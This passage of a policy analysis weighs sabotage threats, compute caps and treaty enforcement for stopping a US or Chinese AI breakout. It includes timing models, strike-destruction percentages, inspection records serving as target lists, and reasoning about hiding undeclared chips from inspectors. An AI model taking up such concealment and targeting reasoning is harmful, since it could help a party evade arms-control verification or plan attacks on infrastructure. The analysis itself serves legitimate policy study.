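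*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique of AGI Rideout, objects that Beijing could see American hardening as preparation for a breakout. Mazarr's strategy has the same problem because it combines openness about policy with the concealment of AI sites. A leader could ease this suspicion by letting inspectors into the sites it protected. The inspectors could confirm that no breakout was under way, but the slower state would still be unable to stop one that began after they left.

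### Whether laboratories and governments are hardening

Public evidence from 2026 suggests that the leading American laboratories are still far from secure enough to stop a determined state. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, argues that a cyber incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, exposed deep flaws in frontier laboratories' security practices. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former state hackers and laboratory executives, had also found severe vulnerabilities. It argued that the United States had to fix them to keep a lasting advantage over the Chinese Communist Party. Such an advantage is a reasonable American goal, but a slower state would fear it.

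Pressure to improve security is growing. In August 2026 the American advocacy group ARI (2026) called on the president to designate AI a critical infrastructure sector, as energy and water already are. It argued that existing federal frameworks were not designed for threats such as poisoned training data, and that a flaw in one widely used model could spread to everything built on it. The designation could also strengthen deterrence by retaliation, because the United States has long warned that it might respond severely to attacks on critical infrastructure.

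AI companies may be gaining some protection from sabotage without building any defences. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If power companies and hospitals depend on the same data centres that a leader would use for a breakout, sabotage will harm more civilians, so the slower state will find it harder to order an attack.

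Physical protection is less advanced. The largest American data centres are above ground, and companies that spread training over several campuses have commercial reasons to do so. Some are also planning sites abroad, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries who want to harm a rival may increasingly target data centres there. The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most in planning to protect its AI campus, but it is responding to Iranian attacks and does not appear to be preparing a breakout.

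Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, would cover data centres, though it was not designed for them. The ABM Treaty would have prohibited Golden Dome, so Washington is moving away from agreed vulnerability even in the nuclear field, where the idea began.

Some security work is secret, so laboratories may be better protected than they look. The weaknesses that remain seem to come from haste and neglect, since neither the United States nor China has promised the other that it will leave its own AI projects exposed. A leader could start fixing these weaknesses now without breaking any agreement.

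## Sabotage threats with compute caps and without them

A leader that hardens its AI projects makes sabotage less likely to succeed. A compute cap, which limits the AI chips a party may hold or the computation it may use for training, can partly offset this effect. A leader with fewer chips needs longer to complete a breakout, so its rival has more time to attack.

The table applies the earlier timing model to four arrangements. The slower state has a breakout time of 18 months, takes 2 months to detect a breakout and another 2 to respond, and can tolerate a lag of 3 months. Equal caps give both states the same breakout time, while unequal caps still leave the leader with a shorter one.

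| Arrangement | Leader's breakout time | Warning after detection | Lag without sabotage | Delay that sabotage must cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caps, with threats | 3 months | 1 month | 17 months | 14 months, but the first attack comes a month late |
| Unequal caps, with threats | 9 months | 7 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| Equal caps, with threats | 18 months | 16 months | 2 months | None |
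| Equal caps, no threats | 18 months | 16 months | 2 months | None |

Without caps, the slower state would have to disable whichever data centres the leader was using, and there might be hundreds if the leader's government had requisitioned chips from every company. With a month of warning, the slower state would have no time to check whether an alarm was real. If it acted on a false alarm, it would be attacking the commercial data centres of a nuclear-armed country that had broken no promise. The leader would object to staying exposed to sabotage, and that exposure would give the slower state little protection.

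The two states could improve on this by agreeing to monitor each other without limiting anything. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes such an exchange of warning as weaker than a cap on capabilities but still useful. If monitoring cut the detection time to two weeks, the first attack would land halfway through month 3, just before the leader finished. The slower state would still have to delay the leader by 12.5 months.

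Unequal caps reduce both problems. An attack in month 4 is no longer late, because the leader has 5 months of work left, and two attacks that each cause a 4-month delay would be enough. By the square-root rule used earlier, a single physical strike would have to destroy about 85 percent of the leader's chips, and the slower state would have to keep the leader from replacing them for 13 months. With a 6-month breakout time and no cap, the strike had to destroy almost 98 percent. The slower state could also spend several months on questions and inspections before attacking. But a mistaken attack would now probably destroy a working agreement as well as some data centres. The slower state would be more likely than the leader to object to unequal caps, since it would be agreeing to be second.

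Under equal caps, the slower state finishes 2 months behind. It can tolerate that lag, so it doesn't need to threaten the other party with sabotage. It might still keep the threat for countries outside the agreement, or because it feared a loss of control and could not tolerate any lag. It would then have 14 months to attack, mostly targeting new construction, and could spend a long time checking whether an alarm was real.

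The United States would object most to equal caps. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to count and cap AI like a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose technology. It also argues that China is behind in models and hardware, so slowing everyone else down works to China's advantage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that their proposed treaty would give up the American lead, but they think avoiding a race is worth it.

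If states had equal caps and made no threats, a false alarm would lead to a restart instead of an attack. Neither country would lose a data centre, but they might begin the race they had agreed to avoid. The honest state might also restart slowly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that build limits into the chips. A cheat could secretly prepare a way around the limits, while its rival would begin to unlock its chips only after detecting the breach. If unlocking took 3 months, the lag would grow from 2 months to 5, and the slower state would again need sabotage or some other way to make up the difference. The paper finds that an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only verified compliance, because a cheat would find it harder to build a large lead.

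### Keeping a cap from wearing away

If two countries had the same number of chips, the one with better algorithms and more experienced researchers would still break out sooner. To equalize breakout times, that country might have to accept a lower compute cap than its rival, and it would be even harder to win domestic support for a lower cap than for an equal one.

A cap on the size of training runs also leaves countries free to accumulate chips, which shortens breakout times even while everyone complies. Gan therefore considers the visible capability gap a poor guide to how long a rival has to respond, since the gap stays frozen during a pause. If the leader's breakout time shrank in the same proportion as the follower's catch-up time does in Gan's calibration, it would fall from 9 months to about 6.5 after one year and 4.3 after two. The first attack would then land only about a week before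 the leader finished.

To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, citing an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year.

A more drastic cap would remove the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries decommissioned their AI chips and the factories that make them, a breakout might take a decade or more. This could make even a large difference in breakout times manageable. Suppose the leader needed ten years and the slower state twelve. The slower state would finish 26 months behind, so it would have to delay the leader by 23 months. But it would have nearly ten years to do so, and its main targets would be chip factories, which are very hard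 to hide. Scher and colleagues decided against this option because the world would lose the benefits of today's AI, and because they think inspectors could keep track of the chips instead.

### The case for threats instead of caps

States can threaten sabotage now, whereas a compute cap needs a signed agreement, inspectors and years of negotiation. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and stop violations. They see deterrence as an "organic pathway toward cooperation", because states that can watch and disable each other's projects could use the same abilities to enforce a later agreement. Deterrence could also put pressure on a government that would otherwise refuse to negotiate.

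Caps may also be unattainable if monitoring them would expose too many secrets. For this reason Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead of traditional arms control. The cartel would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Companies might join to avoid being excluded from lucrative markets. The standards could make military deployments easier to recognise, but they would do little to lengthen a breakout that began with civilian research.

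The case for threats is strongest when they are treated as a first step, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect inspections to follow. But if the leader's breakout time is already only 3 months, threats alone fail in the timing model, and the slower state has little leverage to make the leader negotiate.

Threats would also lose their force over time. *Against racing to AGI* considers it implausible that deterrence could halt AI permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make large data centres unnecessary. Deterrence might still buy time for cooperation to produce something better, but the paper warns that threats could undermine most of that cooperation if they created too much hostility.

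### The case for combining them

Abecassis prefers earlier red lines, at chip fabrication or the concentration of chips in data centres. Sabotage to enforce them would prevent a state from assembling the means of a breakout, so its rivals would not have to interrupt one at the last moment.

Suppose a cap left the leader with too few chips for an intelligence recursion. It would have to spend 12 months building and filling a data centre before it could do the remaining 3 months of work, so its breakout time would be 15 months instead of 3. If the slower state noticed the construction in month 2, it could attack in month 4, when the target was still a building site, and would need to delay the leader by only 2 months. If the attack was a mistake, the other side would lose a half-finished building, which would be much easier to forgive than the loss of a working data centre.

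A limit on concentrated computing power would be difficult to adopt because the United States already has data centres that exceed it. The country would first have to dismantle some sites or put them under supervision. Abecassis suggests combining threats with inducements, such as a credible promise to share AI's benefits. A leader would probably need some inducement of this kind before it accepted limits on sites it already had.

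Barnett and Scher reach a similar position by asking what would keep a "Threat of Sabotage" regime stable. The three main factors they identify are how well states can see each other's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and how long a breakout would take. Each side needs enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage, but a longer breakout time can compensate if either is lacking. Countries could improve visibility by agreeing early not to put data centres in bunkers or submarines. They could also set up their means of sabotage together, and Barnett and Scher seek a politically acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers".

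Barnett and Scher note that limiting chips might not be enough once AI can automate AI research, because breakout times could then be very short even with limited computing power. Countries might then have to delete their strongest models and go back to weaker ones. Verifying the deletion would be very difficult, since a government could keep a hidden copy. A cap that states adopt before anyone fully automates AI research would therefore be much more useful than the same cap adopted afterward.

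Under a regime of threats, they rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rate both risks as low under a coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgements. Much of the case for combining threats with caps comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Abecassis, Barnett and Scher all work. The institute wants to stop the development of superintelligence altogether. Someone who wanted only to preserve a balance of power might accept a looser cap.

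### What a draft treaty would allow

The proposed treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules for acting against a violator. Airstrikes, which Yudkowsky called for in 2023, would be the last step in its enforcement procedure. Countries would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and allow runs above $10^{22}$ only with approval. They would keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in declared, monitored facilities. The rules would be the same for every country, but each would keep its existing chips, so the United States would probably still have the shorter breakout time. The treaty would therefore in practice combine unequal caps with threats.

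An Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

| Step | Who may take it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | Any member | The accused must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and explain within 5 days |
| Inspect a suspected site | The Council, by consensus | Credible information; access within 24 hours; at most 20 inspections per country a year |
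| Require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions | The Council | It has found a violation |
| Carry out sabotage or a military attack | Any member | "Credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence that breaks the agreement, or of an imminent intention to do such work |

Scher and colleagues call the last step a Protective Action. It could include hacking, seizing chips or bombing a data centre, and a member could take it against any country, including one outside the treaty. It must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured attack, and the Council reviews it afterwards.

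The early steps, questions and an inspection, are quick enough for the timing model. They could take little more than a week if the Council agreed at once, which would fit even into one month of warning. Sanctions usually take much longer to work, so a member facing a short breakout would probably declare an emergency and skip them.

The Council is the weak point because inspections need its consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft borrows its inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the approval rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's own council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar safeguard, which Patell and Guest cite as a precedent for automatic penalties. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions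 returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later despite Russian and Chinese opposition.

If the Council were deadlocked, a member could still attack on its own judgement of the evidence. In the most dangerous case, a dispute between the United States and China, each country would therefore decide whether to attack much as it would under MAIM. A state that had secretly broken the treaty would probably also break its promise not to retaliate. The rules would matter more to everyone else, because they would help other governments judge whether an attack was justified and give an innocent country a recognised way to clear its name.

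Scher and colleagues base the right to attack partly on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disputed how far the article permits a state to act before an attack. Members would accept a broad reading in advance by signing the treaty, but non-members would not have accepted it.

A state could also leave openly. Under the draft, it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. After that, other countries could still attack it if it worked towards superintelligence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a notice period of 4 months, shorter than in most of the 86 treaties in an earlier survey. The notice period adds to the warning time if the departing state respects the caps until it leaves. A leader with a 9-month breakout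 time would finish 13 months after giving 4 months' notice, or 21 months after giving 12. The same paper warns that if an agreement has a fixed end date, developers may prepare for a faster restart before it expires.

### Inspection records as a list of targets

Every 90 days, members of the proposed treaty would have to report the location, type and quantity of the chips in their declared clusters, and how the chips were connected. The treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China, which would give each country an up-to-date list of places to attack. That is partly intentional. Scher and colleagues write that chips in fewer places are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary", which makes deterrence by denial more effective.

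Nuclear powers have exchanged such information before. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates of their declared strategic weapons. But both had submarines at sea that could retaliate even if an attack destroyed every listed site, while an AI leader would have no such reserve unless it hid one.

Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies already know where the largest data centres are, so the list would reveal little about those sites. An attacker would learn more from the records about smaller sites, and about which buildings held the chips best suited to training.

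A leader that feared a mistaken attack might therefore leave some chips undeclared as insurance. Suppose that its breakout time was 9 months and the slower state destroyed every declared chip in month 4. If the leader had hidden a tenth of its chips, the square-root rule implies that it would finish almost 11 months late, which is more than the 8-month delay the slower state needs. If it had hidden a fifth, it would finish only about 6 months late, which is too short a delay. A low cap makes a fifth easier to hide. If the leader were capped at 500,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth would be 100,000, the top of the range that *How to Catch a GPU* did not rule out for secret sites.

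The threat of sabotage could lead even governments that don't plan a breakout to hide chips as insurance, which would weaken the caps. It could also cause more false alarms, because a rival couldn't tell whether the leader wanted hidden chips as insurance or for a breakout. Without the threat, governments would have less reason to hide chips, but also less to fear if inspectors found them.

Barnett and Scher suggest that secret data centres would be much less likely if the major powers began tracking all AI chips before they had reason to hide them. A country could also submit its list of sites in encrypted form and reveal one site at a time when inspectors asked. Inspectors could still check the list, but a sudden attack on every site would be harder. Inspections would still reveal some targeting information, because inspectors cannot verify chips without knowing where they are.

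The MAIM proposal recommends keeping data centres far from cities, but Scher and colleagues do not require this. They argue that attackers could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby. That is plausible if the attackers hack the cooling system but less so if they use a missile, so countries that expected to rely on missiles would have good reason to add a distance requirement.

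### A promise not to exploit the lead

A slower state might also accept unequal breakout times if it believed that the leader would not use superintelligence against it. In the timing model, a credible promise would raise the tolerable lag. Under the unequal caps described above, the slower state would finish 11 months behind without sabotage. If a promise raised its tolerable lag from 3 months to 7, it would need to delay the leader by 4 months instead of 8. If the promise raised the tolerable lag to 11 months, the slower state would need no sabotage.

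Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that rivals would believe such a promise. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of deliberately building trust. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, they ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, and they identify two main obstacles.

One difficulty, called the power shift problem, is that a promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed, when penalties that seem large today may have become trivial. Suppose that exploiting superintelligence would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government. If showing goodwill now meant giving up 30, that government would gladly do so, wait until it was dominant, and still come out 70 ahead, so America's rivals would learn almost nothing from the gesture. A penalty for breaking the promise would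 be better, because a restrained government would never incur it. But a penalty of 30 would also leave an aggressive government 70 ahead, so the penalty would have to exceed 100. Damage to America's reputation would probably not be enough, since a dominant country would depend much less on others' goodwill.

The other obstacle is the type shift problem, which is that a government's intentions can change. A new president might have different aims, or the same president might become more ambitious once domination became possible. If China were 95 percent sure that the current American government was restrained, but saw a 20 percent chance of that changing, it could be only about 76 percent sure that the promise would last.

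Patell and Guest suggest placing something valuable in escrow, giving it to a third party that can keep it if a promise is broken. The United States might put many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could leave the chips there indefinitely because it could still use them, whereas money returned on a fixed date would restrain it only until that date. But a country with superintelligence might recapture the chips or no longer need them. Scher and colleagues mention a similar arrangement as a way to discourage withdrawal from their treaty. Chips abroad might also be easier for a rival to sabotage, so escrow could strengthen the rival's threat of sabotage as well as the United States' promise not to attack.

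Other measures would need no new technology. American developers could instruct their AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could require the president to consult it before using force. Patell and Guest think that any one of these would probably be inadequate but that several together might be enough. A more ambitious guarantee would be to build only AI systems that are incapable of helping to dominate another country. To trust this, rivals would have to be sure that no other powerful systems existed, which might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Inspections for a compute cap would supply some of this information, so a cap could make the guarantee easier to believe.

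The promise does not have to be perfect if rivals are already uncertain. Suppose China thought there was a 60 percent chance that a decisive advantage was possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would gain one if it was, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then use it against China. The overall chance would be about 22 percent. If American restraint halved the last figure, the overall chance would fall to about 11 percent, which might make a preventive attack seem not worth the risk. The promise would also only need to last until China caught up or the balance of power otherwise changed.

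For a slower state that mainly feared a loss of control, the tolerable lag would stay at zero however firmly it believed the promise.
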